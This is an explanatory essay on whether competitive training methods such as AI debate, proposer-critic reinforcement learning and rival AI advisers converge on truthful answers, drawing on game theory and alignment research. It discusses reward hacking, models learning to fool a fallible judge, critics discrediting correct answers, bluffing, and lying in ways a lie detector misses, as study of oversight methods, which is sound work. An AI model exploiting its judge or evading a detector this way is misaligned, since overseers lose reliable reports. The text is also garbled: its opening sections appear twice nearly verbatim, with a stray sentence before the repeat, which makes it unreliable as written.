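# Do competing reward-seeking components in AI training converge on truthful outputs?

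## What does it mean for competing components to converge on the truth?

Several methods for training language models set one model against another and reward each for winning rather than for being right. The hope, which goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is that telling the truth will be the best way to win. These methods matter most for questions whose answers people cannot check themselves.

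In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind using contests over competition mathematics problems. In each contest, one model wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and a second model read the solution and wrote a short attack on it. A third model, smaller and generally weaker, read both and voted on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled this vote eight times per contest and used the results as the score. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the attacker 0.25. They used the answer key only to measure how the training was going, not to score the contests.

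The training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces many outputs. Each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. "Reward-seeking" need only mean that whatever raises the reward becomes more common, whether or not the model wants anything. The solver is called the proposer, the attacker is called the critic, and the model whose verdict sets the reward is called the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the first two Alice and Bob. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout.

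Without the critic, this would be reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's judgment determines the reward. If a program instead determined the reward by comparing the final answer with the ground truth, it would be reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLVR applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. A person or a model has to judge outputs such as research plans and summaries of long documents.

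Training can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is a little too ready to accept solutions written in a confident tone. Those solutions earn more reward than they deserve, so they become more common, and the reward rises while the answers get no better or even get worse. This is a form of reward hacking called judge hacking, because it exploits the judge's errors. The critic is meant to make this harder, since it earns reward when the judge rejects a confident but wrong solution. But the critic's reward comes from the same fallible judge, so the critic can exploit the judge's errors too.

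### What an equilibrium is

If the proposer's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*, so what one player gains, the other loses. The rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make them add up to zero without changing either player's best move, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the mathematics case, a single policy plays both roles under different prompts, which makes the training self-play.

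Write R(A, B) for the proposer's average reward when policy A proposes and policy B criticises. A pair of policies A\* and B\* is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone:

R(A, B\*) ≤ R(A\*, B\*) ≤ R(A\*, B), for every A and every B.

The left-hand inequality means that no other proposer does better against B\*, and the right-hand one means that no other critic pushes the proposer's reward any lower. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out that they need an equilibrium between whole policies, rather than between moves in one debate. A\* is a way of answering every question in the training distribution, so it can be an equilibrium policy and still get some questions wrong. They therefore ask only that errors stay below some small fraction of cases.

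"Converging on the truth" then means that training brings the two policies to or near such a pair, and that the proposer's answers there are all or nearly all true.

### Three tests

That definition combines claims that can fail separately. Irving and colleagues listed the hope that the equilibria are truthful separately from the hope that training can find them, and Buhl and colleagues also make this distinction. It helps to turn each claim into a named test.

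The equilibrium test is whether the game has an equilibrium in which the answers are true. It also matters whether untruthful equilibria exist. The zero-sum structure helps a bit here, because each player's average reward is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. A policy of false answers can therefore be an equilibrium alongside a truthful one only if it earns exactly the same average reward, which could happen on questions where the judge cannot tell the true answers from the false ones however good the arguments are.

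One test of convergence is whether training reaches the truthful equilibrium. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier theory for mostly skipping this question. A winning strategy for the correct answer may exist without the learner being able to find it. In their model, the debaters never see the true answers and don't know the judge's standard in advance. They have to infer it from the verdicts, one per question. The paper therefore counts how often the verdict goes against the proposer separately from how often the proposer's answer is wrong. If both debaters knew the judge's standard and played perfectly, both counts would be zero. While they are still learning, a proposer can win with a wrong answer or lose with a right one. Lechner and colleagues also construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers,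 although two cooperating debaters with access to the same judge could do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

Training can also stall at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either policy helps, though some larger change might. Buhl and colleagues distinguish this from a global equilibrium. When the reward levels off, that is evidence only of a local equilibrium.

One test of a convergence result is whether it holds when the judge makes mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over a long training run but worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that every debater can learn to exploit. Lechner and colleagues give a reason for more concern, because wrong verdicts can do much more harm in learning from debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In the ordinary setting, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* corrupted labels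 cause roughly *k* extra mistakes plus lower-order terms, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of corruption. With debate verdicts, for any constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes.

I don't want to overstate the conflict.

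## What does it mean for competing components to converge on the truth?

Several methods for training language models set one model against another. Each model earns reward for winning, whether or not it is right. The hope, dating back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is that telling the truth is the best way to win. These methods matter most for questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves.

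In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems. One model wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and a second wrote a short attack on it. A third model, smaller and generally weaker, read both and voted on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled this vote eight times per contest and used the results as the score. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the attacker 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure how the training was going, not to set the scores.

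The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. "Reward-seeking" need only mean that training makes whatever raises the reward more common, whether or not the model wants anything. The solver is called the proposer, the attacker is called the critic, and the model whose verdict sets the reward is called the judge. Kenton and colleagues name the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout.

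Without the critic, this would be reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdict supplies the reward. If a program compared the final answer with the ground truth instead, it would be reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLVR applies only where outputs can be verified objectively, and even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. A person or a model has to judge outputs such as research plans and summaries of long documents.

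Judges make mistakes, and training reinforces outputs that exploit them. Suppose the judge is slightly too likely to accept solutions written in a confident tone. Those solutions score higher than they should, so they become more common, and the reward rises while the answers get no better or even get worse. This is reward hacking, and more specifically judge hacking, since the errors are the judge's. The critic is meant to make this harder, because it earns reward when the judge rejects a confident wrong solution. But the critic's reward comes from the same fallible judge, so the critic can hack the judge too.

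### What an equilibrium is

If the proposer's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing either player's best move, so the game is effectively zero-sum. In the mathematics case, a single policy plays both roles under different prompts, which makes the training self-play.

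Write R(A, B) for the proposer's average reward when policy A proposes and policy B criticises. A pair of policies A\* and B\* is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone:

R(A, B\*) ≤ R(A\*, B\*) ≤ R(A\*, B), for every A and every B.

The left-hand inequality means that no other proposer does better against B\*. The right-hand one means that no other critic pushes the proposer's reward any lower. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that they need an equilibrium between whole policies, not just good moves in one debate. A\* is a way of answering every question in the training distribution, so a policy can come close to equilibrium and still get some questions wrong. They therefore ask only that errors stay below some small fraction of cases.

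"Converging on the truth" means that training brings the two policies to such a pair, or near it, and that the proposer's answers there are all or nearly all true.

### Three tests

That definition combines claims that can fail separately. Irving and colleagues distinguished the hope that the equilibria are truthful from the hope that training can find them, and Buhl and colleagues also keep the two separate. It helps to restate each claim as a named test.

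The equilibrium test is whether the game has an equilibrium in which the answers are true. It also matters whether the game has untruthful equilibria. The zero-sum structure helps a bit here, because each player gets the same average reward in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. A policy of false answers can therefore be in equilibrium when a truthful one is only if it gets exactly the same average reward, which could happen on questions where the judge cannot tell the two apart however good the arguments are.

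The training test is whether training reaches the truthful equilibrium. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) say that earlier theory largely skipped this question. A winning strategy for the correct answer may exist even if the learner cannot find it. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standard in advance. They have to infer it from one verdict per question, and they never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues therefore count how often the verdict goes against the proposer separately from how often the proposer's answer is wrong. If both players knew the judge's standard and played perfectly, both counts would be zero. While the players are still learning, a proposer can win with a wrong answer or lose with a right one. They also show that in some cases opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, although two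 cooperating debaters could do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

Training can also stall. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium, where no small change to either policy helps, from a global one, where no change of any size helps. A levelling-off of the reward is evidence only of a local equilibrium.

The judge-error test is whether the result still holds when the judge makes mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over a long training run, but worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can learn to exploit. Lechner and colleagues give a reason for more concern, because errors can do much more damage when learning from debate verdicts than in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* corrupted labels cause roughly *k* extra mistakes plus lower-order terms, so the learner's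 error rate approaches the rate of corruption. With debate verdicts, for any constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are wrong.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lechner and colleagues allow wrong verdicts to fall anywhere, including where they do the most damage, and random errors rarely fall in such harmful places. But the argument that errors wash out depends heavily on the errors being random, and reward hacking searches for non-random ones.

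### True answers, honest models and correct verdicts

Writers on debate sometimes use "honest" and "truthful" interchangeably, though they are different properties. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements are true and honest if its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates lying from inaccuracy. A lie requires a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and an intent that the listener accept it, whereas a belief that differs from the ground truth is only inaccurate. A model that miscalculates and sincerely reports its result is therefore honest but wrong, while one that computes 12 but writes 15 because the judge seems to favour 15 is dishonest even if 15 is correct.

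Converging on truthful outputs concerns the answers a model states, and its beliefs matter mainly when lie detectors are used. Two terms can be confusing here. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers, so their "honest" equilibrium is one with true outputs, whatever the model believes. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how well a model's beliefs match ground truth, whereas proposer accuracy measures how well the proposer's stated answers match it.

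The outputs also don't all have to be true. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they would keep only the proposer's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. They would still regard the protocol as working correctly if the critic lied, as long as the pressure made the proposer's first answer right.

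Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, which is different from judge accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match ground truth. Here are invented figures for 100 answers before training and after two different training runs.

| Per 100 answers (invented) | Before training | After: critic discredits correct answers | After: proposer fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
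| Correct answers (proposer accuracy) | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 8 | 2 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts (judge accuracy) | 80 | 58 | 53 |
| Proposer's wins | 56 | 42 | 93 |

In the middle column, the proposer has improved by 20 points while the judge has got worse by 22. The critic has learned to make good solutions look bad, and the judge now rejects half of them. Training still gives the proposer a strong incentive to be correct, because a correct answer wins 50% of the time and a wrong one only 10%. In the right-hand column, the judge is only slightly less accurate, but the incentive is weak because a correct answer wins 96% of the time and a wrong one 90%.

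Judge accuracy alone therefore says rather little about the incentive. It also depends on the mix of answers: a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right. Partly for this reason Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the ground truth perfectly and 0 when the two are uncorrelated:

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

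TP and FN count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN do the same for the wrong answers. The value is about 0.59, 0.32 and 0.12 for the three columns. But a developer without an answer key can't compute any of this. They see only the bottom row, which is misleading both times because it falls when the answers improve and rises when they get worse.

### "Without explicit design", read two ways

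These schemes are attractive because truth might emerge without anyone explicitly designing for it. On a weak reading, this means that no truth labels enter the reward. The mathematics case qualifies, since the answer key plays no part in the scoring. The reward still contains information about truth, because the judge has some mathematical ability. If the judge's votes were coin flips, every answer would earn one half on average, and competition would not favour the correct one.

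A strong reading also requires that nobody designs rules, roles or limits, so that competition alone produces the convergence. The mathematics case falls far short of this. Kenton and colleagues fixed who speaks first, told the judge to decide on the correctness of the final answer, hid each player's private reasoning from the opponent and the judge, and penalised critiques that exceeded a cap of 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explicitly describe people designing the rules, auditing the results and revising the protocol. Success under those conditions supports only the weak reading. Conversely, a simple contest decided by an answer key would have almost no designed rules but many truth labels.

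The strong reading is a matter of degree, because someone always has to decide what counts as winning. The useful question is how much else a scheme needs to produce true answers.

### Which methods the question covers

Of these families, debate before a judge has the most theory behind it. It includes the one-sided attack in the mathematics case and the symmetrical version, in which each player states and defends an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

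Another family of methods trains the policy against an opponent that does not have to argue. The opponent may be a critic whose claims someone can check, a lie detector (a classifier that estimates whether a statement is a lie), or an attacker that searches for inputs on which the policy fails. The judge-error test also applies here. For example, a policy that faces a lie detector can raise its reward by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses.

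In mutual critique, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge and often no training. "Competition" and "equilibrium" apply only loosely here, since there may be no reward to compete for. The equilibrium test reduces to whether the models settle on a true answer, and the judge-error test reduces to whether the exchange can correct a mistake they all share.

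## Why might competition favour truth when nobody is rewarded for it?

Irving and colleagues rest the case for debate on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, so a debater trained only to win will tell the truth. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

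In their game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater now switches to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali has already beaten Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything that matters about a holiday, and the judge only has to assess where that line ends. If the debaters are strong, the result is also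 evidence about the arguments nobody made, since a debater with a better one would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in Go can still guess which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

### Halving the dispute

The argument is easiest to see in a long calculation. It starts with 1, and each of its 1,024 steps multiplies by 3 and keeps only the last two digits. The correct result is 81. There is a shortcut, but the judge doesn't know it and is willing to check only one multiplication. The proposer writes 07 instead of 03 at step 601, does every other step correctly and announces 89. The critic knows that 89 is wrong. On each turn, the proposer must state the value halfway along the disputed stretch, and the critic accepts or rejects it. If the critic rejects it, the dispute moves to the first half of the stretch; otherwise, it moves to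 the second.

| Turn | Midpoint (step) | Proposer's value | True value | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 41 | 41 | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | 09 | 61 | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | 69 | 01 | 512 to 640 |
| 4 | 576 | 21 | 21 | 576 to 640 |
| 5 | 608 | 09 | 61 | 576 to 608 |
| 6 | 592 | 41 | 41 | 592 to 608 |
| 7 | 600 | 01 | 01 | 600 to 608 |
| 8 | 604 | 89 | 81 | 600 to 604 |
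| 9 | 602 | 21 | 09 | 600 to 602 |
| 10 | 601 | 07 | 03 | 600 to 601 |

After ten turns, both players agree that the value after step 600 is 01 but disagree about the next value. The judge multiplies 1 by 3, gets 3, and rules against the proposer.

A proposer with a false answer can't win by changing its claims partway through. As long as the critic accepts only true values, the disputed stretch always starts at a true value and ends at a false one. When that stretch is down to a single step, no correct multiplication leads from the true value to the false one. A dishonest critic also loses to an honest proposer, because it eventually has to dispute a step that the judge can see is right. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one turn, so thirty turns are enough for about a billion steps.

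Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual theoretical standard for "feasible". A judge limited to polynomial time can settle the questions in the class P without help. With one model supplying evidence, the judge can settle those in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, such as the completed grid for a sudoku. Adding a reply from an opponent lets the judge settle more questions, and so does each extra round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, optimal debate settles every question in PSPACE, the class a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody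 has proved it.

With halving, the computer's memory limits how long the debate can get. A computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* possible states, so it must finish within 2^*m* steps or repeat a state and loop forever. The players can narrow 2^*m* steps down to one in *m* turns. On each turn the proposer writes down one state, which takes *m* bits, and at the end the judge checks one step. The debate is therefore short even when the calculation would take too long to run.

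The result assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and finding the true midpoints may require running the whole calculation. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the flaw, and training may not produce optimal play. The halving method also works only for deterministic calculations, not for simulations that involve chance. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It shows that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what the system can do.

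### An experiment with a few pixels

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else.

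| How the judge got its pixels | Right with 4 pixels | Right with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change its digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

This experiment is usually summarised by the rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which probably overstates the benefit of debate. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, but with a committed liar it compared only the two that the debaters had named. The liar had an advantage too, because it won the image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar was free to change its digit, the judge again chose among all ten, and debate raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

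This is evidence about the equilibrium test but not about training, because no debater was trained. The researchers decided in advance who would be honest, and a search algorithm with full access to the judge chose the pixels. Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest one could not show the evidence that would have exposed such a lie, such as a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

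### Rival advocates

Economists had studied whether competition favours truth decades earlier, with lobbyists, litigants and sellers instead of AI models. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their setting, a party can withhold information but cannot lie successfully, because the information is verifiable.

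Suppose a seller can prove that a product's quality is some number from 1 to 10. A buyer who understands the seller's motives treats silence as bad news. The seller of a 10 therefore proves it. Silence now implies a 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 proves it too, and so on down the scale. The buyer learns the quality even though the seller has no rival. Milgrom and Roberts find competition unnecessary in cases like this because the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want.

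A naive buyer instead assumes that an unlabelled product is average, about 5.5, so every seller with something worse keeps quiet. Adding a second seller may not help, for instance if both products have the same fault. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Someone who profits from exposing the fault will expose it, and the buyer no longer has to infer anything from silence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the general result that if in every possible state of the world some party wants that state known, the only equilibrium reveals everything.

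Debaters in a zero-sum debate have opposed interests by construction. Verifiable evidence is harder to obtain, since a language model can invent a lemma or a citation. Irving and colleagues partly avoided this problem in an informal version of the image game for people. The debaters argued in words about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. If a debater lied about a pixel's colour, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win. If the opponent revealed nothing, a judge who understood this incentive could take the claim as true, so most claims needed no proof.

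Whether competition favours truth also depends on who can produce which evidence. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance exceeds 50%. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works for each patient, or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both reveal everything, each sells to 34%. But if only one discloses, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. A cartel of the two companies would reveal everything. Full disclosure would also be an equilibrium between competitors if each could publish results on the other's drug.

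The general condition, called Blackwell-connectedness, is that each party can unilaterally bring about any more informative outcome that the whole group could reach. Under that condition, a cartel never reveals strictly more than competitors do, whatever the parties want. If it did, at least one party would prefer the fuller disclosure and could have made it alone. In debate, this means the critic must be able to produce evidence about the proposer's answer as well as its own, and to match anything the two could show together.

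Debate fits some of their other assumptions badly. They assume that parties disclose simultaneously, and the result can fail when parties take turns, because one may stay quiet for fear of what its disclosure would provoke. They also assume that nobody can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages, which a model that writes quickly and at length can easily do. The word cap on critiques in the mathematics case limits this problem, but the cap is a rule that the designers added.

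### Models that want different things

In debate, the players care only about the verdict. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study models, or the companies behind them, that care about what the user ends up doing. Each model has its own utility, a number for how much it values each action in each state of the world, and no model's utility has to be close to the user's. Some weighted combination of them does. With weights *w*ᵢ that are non-negative and add up to one, and a constant *c*, the condition is

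|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action *a* and state *y*,

where *U*ᵢ is model *i*'s utility and *u* is the user's. The theorem is that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a single, perfectly aligned model. It holds if such a model could get the user to her best action, or if the user tries out all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best.

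Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers favour their sponsors' drugs. In a two-model version with invented numbers, half the patients do better on drug A and half on drug B. Each model's utility is the same as the doctor's, plus 0.2 for its own drug and minus 0.2 for the other.

| Patient and prescription | Doctor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A, gets A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Needs A, gets B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
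| Needs B, gets A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Needs B, gets B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Model A's utility is highest when everyone gets drug A, and model B's is highest when everyone gets drug B. But the average of their utilities equals the doctor's in every row, so ε is zero. If the doctor averaged less than 0.7, at least one model would also average less than 0.7. That model could raise its average to 0.7 by disclosing all its information to the doctor, since correct prescribing gives each model (0.9 + 0.5)/2. The doctor therefore averages at least 0.7 in every equilibrium.

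Now suppose there are also a few patients who need no drug. For them, the doctor values prescribing nothing at 0.5 and either drug at 0.4. Both models value prescribing nothing at only 0.1, because each sponsor loses a sale. Drug A for these patients is worth 0.6 to model A and 0.2 to model B. If both models recommend drug A and say nothing more, neither gains by telling the doctor that these patients need no drug, and she keeps overprescribing. No choice of weights removes a bias that both models share, so the smallest possible ε is now 0.2 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.4.

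The condition is therefore much more plausible if the models' biases differ. Collina and colleagues prove that the average of many models comes close to the user's utility if each developer aims at that utility and their errors are independent and average out to zero. With 10 actions and 10 states, their formula requires about 415 models to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability. Adding models doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Developers train on much of the same text and optimise for similar human ratings, so independence looks like the weakest assumption.

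Their experiments give the condition some support. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini in 100 different ways to score 1,000 ethical scenarios, and did a similar exercise with film ratings. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant on the ethical scenarios, and about 75% less on the films. On opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did. The plain average did poorly, however, and on films it was worse than the best single variant. It should have done well if the errors had been random and independent. The theorem can still apply, because it only requires that suitable weights exist, even if nobody knows them. But it also requires the combination to be close in the worst case, and the experiments measured average error.

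The theorem also gives no useful guarantee when the players are rewarded only for winning. Suppose the proposer's utility depends only on acceptance and the critic's only on rejection. Neither utility depends on whether the answer is true, so no weighted combination of them does either. The utility of a user who wants true answers accepted and false ones rejected is therefore at least 0.5 away from every combination. Even at a distance of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the user loses at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, which rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. In the doctor's case, each model's utility already gave some weight to the patient's interests, and competition cancelled out the rest. In pure debate, truthfulness has to come from the judge and the evidence.

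### When the winning answer is wrong

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model of debate to find out when it fails. The world is a list of hidden features, and the correct answer to the question is the value, between 0 and 1, of some function of those features. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each. The judge can check any feature, so neither debater gains by lying about one. At the end, the judge forms the belief that the revealed features support, and the debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins.

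If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on *N* + 1, the true answer can lose. For example, suppose each debater has four turns (*N* = 4) and the question is whether an odd number of five switches are on, where each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge has seen all five, the chance that the number is odd stays at one half, because an unseen switch could change the answer. A debater who answers "one half" can therefore win by revealing only irrelevant features, since its opponent can reveal only four switches. The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the winning answer is always off by 0.5. If each debater had a fifth turn, the true answer would always win.

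An answer of "one half" at least looks like an admission of ignorance, although both debaters know better, but other questions produce confident errors. Suppose five rare faults, each with a prior probability of 1%, have all occurred in a machine, and the question is whether all five did. The honest debater reveals four of them, but the judge still gives the fifth only a 1% chance, so the winning answer is 0.01 when the true answer is 1. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions where stalling helps a debater win, because an objection takes one turn to raise and several to answer.

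These failures depend partly on a judge who doesn't ask why a debater revealed what it did. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. A sophisticated judge, in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, would notice that the debater arguing "no" never showed that one fault was absent, though doing so would have won the debate at once. The same reasoning helps with five switches, because if a debater could settle the question by revealing the last switch and doesn't, the result would presumably count against it. It helps much less with twenty switches and four turns each, when neither debater can settle the question.

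Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If the swap changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The check doesn't detect the problem in the switches example, though, because the judge's estimate ends at one half whoever goes first.

Kovařík and Carey's debaters can reveal features but cannot make summary claims, such as "an odd number of the first half are on". Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to be critical to debate's success, because they can make a debate much shorter. For example, a proposer might say that an odd number of 1,024 switches are on. The proposer states whether the number on in each half is odd or even, and the critic picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten turns only one switch is left for the judge to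 check. If the debaters could only reveal features, each side would need 1,024 turns to guarantee the right answer. Halving works because the rules force the proposer to commit to claims about switches the judge will never see, and let the critic choose which of those claims to test.

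## Does training reach the truthful equilibrium, if there is one?

A debate game can have a truthful equilibrium that training never reaches. The halving argument describes how perfect players would play, but it doesn't explain how two models that start with poor strategies would learn to play that way. Each model adjusts to an opponent that is also adjusting, so a reply that wins at one point in training may lose later.

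Matching pennies is the simplest game with this problem. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the spoiler wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Suppose the matcher starts at 80% heads and the spoiler at 50%, and each gradually shifts towards whatever does better against the other's current mix.

| Point in the cycle | Matcher shows heads | Spoiler shows heads | What happens next |
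|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | Spoiler shifts to tails |
| One quarter | 50% | 20% | Matcher shifts to tails |
| Halfway | 20% | 50% | Spoiler shifts to heads |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% | Matcher shifts to heads |
| Full cycle | 80% | 50% | The cycle repeats |

Over a full cycle, both players average the equilibrium value of 50%, but they are never both at 50% at the same moment. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this cycling occurs for a broad family of learning algorithms. If the equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires the players to mix all their options, almost every path of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started, even when the players use different algorithms from the family.

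Their proof assumes infinitely small steps, and larger steps can push the players away from the equilibrium. Suppose each update moves a player by a tenth of the opponent's distance from 50%. The pair's distance from the equilibrium then grows by about 0.5% per update, and after a little over a hundred updates one player is showing almost all heads or almost all tails. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that under a standard learning algorithm with random play, the players' actual behavior similarly concentrates around fixed choices, which is the opposite of the equilibrium in matching pennies.

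A small pull towards the centre turns the spiral inward. If each update also shrinks both players' distances from 50% by 1%, the initial gap of 30 points falls to about 18 after a hundred updates. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can have a similar steadying effect. But the starting model may not be truthful, so training may settle somewhere between that model and the truthful equilibrium.

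### The average policy and the final one

A player's regret is the reward it would have gained by using the best single strategy throughout, against the same opposing moves, minus the reward it actually got. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero whatever the opponent does. Let ε₁ be the proposer's average regret and ε₂ the critic's. Let Ā be the strategy of picking one of the proposer's past policies at random, and B̄ the same for the critic. Then

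max R(A, B̄) − ε₁ ≤ average reward ≤ min R(Ā, B) + ε₂,

where the maximum is over every proposer policy A and the minimum over every critic policy B. It follows that neither player can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by abandoning Ā or B̄, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium.

This guarantee applies to a random draw from all the policies in the run, so to use it, a developer would have to save every version of the model and draw one for each question. Averaging the versions' weights isn't equivalent, and developers usually deploy a single model from late in training. The guarantee can also fail if the game changes. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) shows that when the payoffs vary periodically, average play may not converge even though the equilibrium stays the same. A training run that rotates through different kinds of question might have this problem.

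A hypothetical debate game shows why the difference matters. The proposer either answers honestly or bluffs with a polished false answer. The critic can either test the reasoning or attack the presentation. The table gives the judge's acceptance rates.

| | Critic tests reasoning | Critic attacks presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 90% | 80% |
| Bluff | 5% | 95% |

If every answer is honest, the critic wins more often by attacking the presentation. The proposer then gets more reward by bluffing, which leads the critic back to testing the reasoning. At equilibrium, the proposer bluffs 10% of the time and the critic tests the reasoning 15% of the time. If both start at 50% and learn in very small steps, using an algorithm from the family Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, the share of bluffs averages 10% over each cycle but swings between almost zero and 64%.

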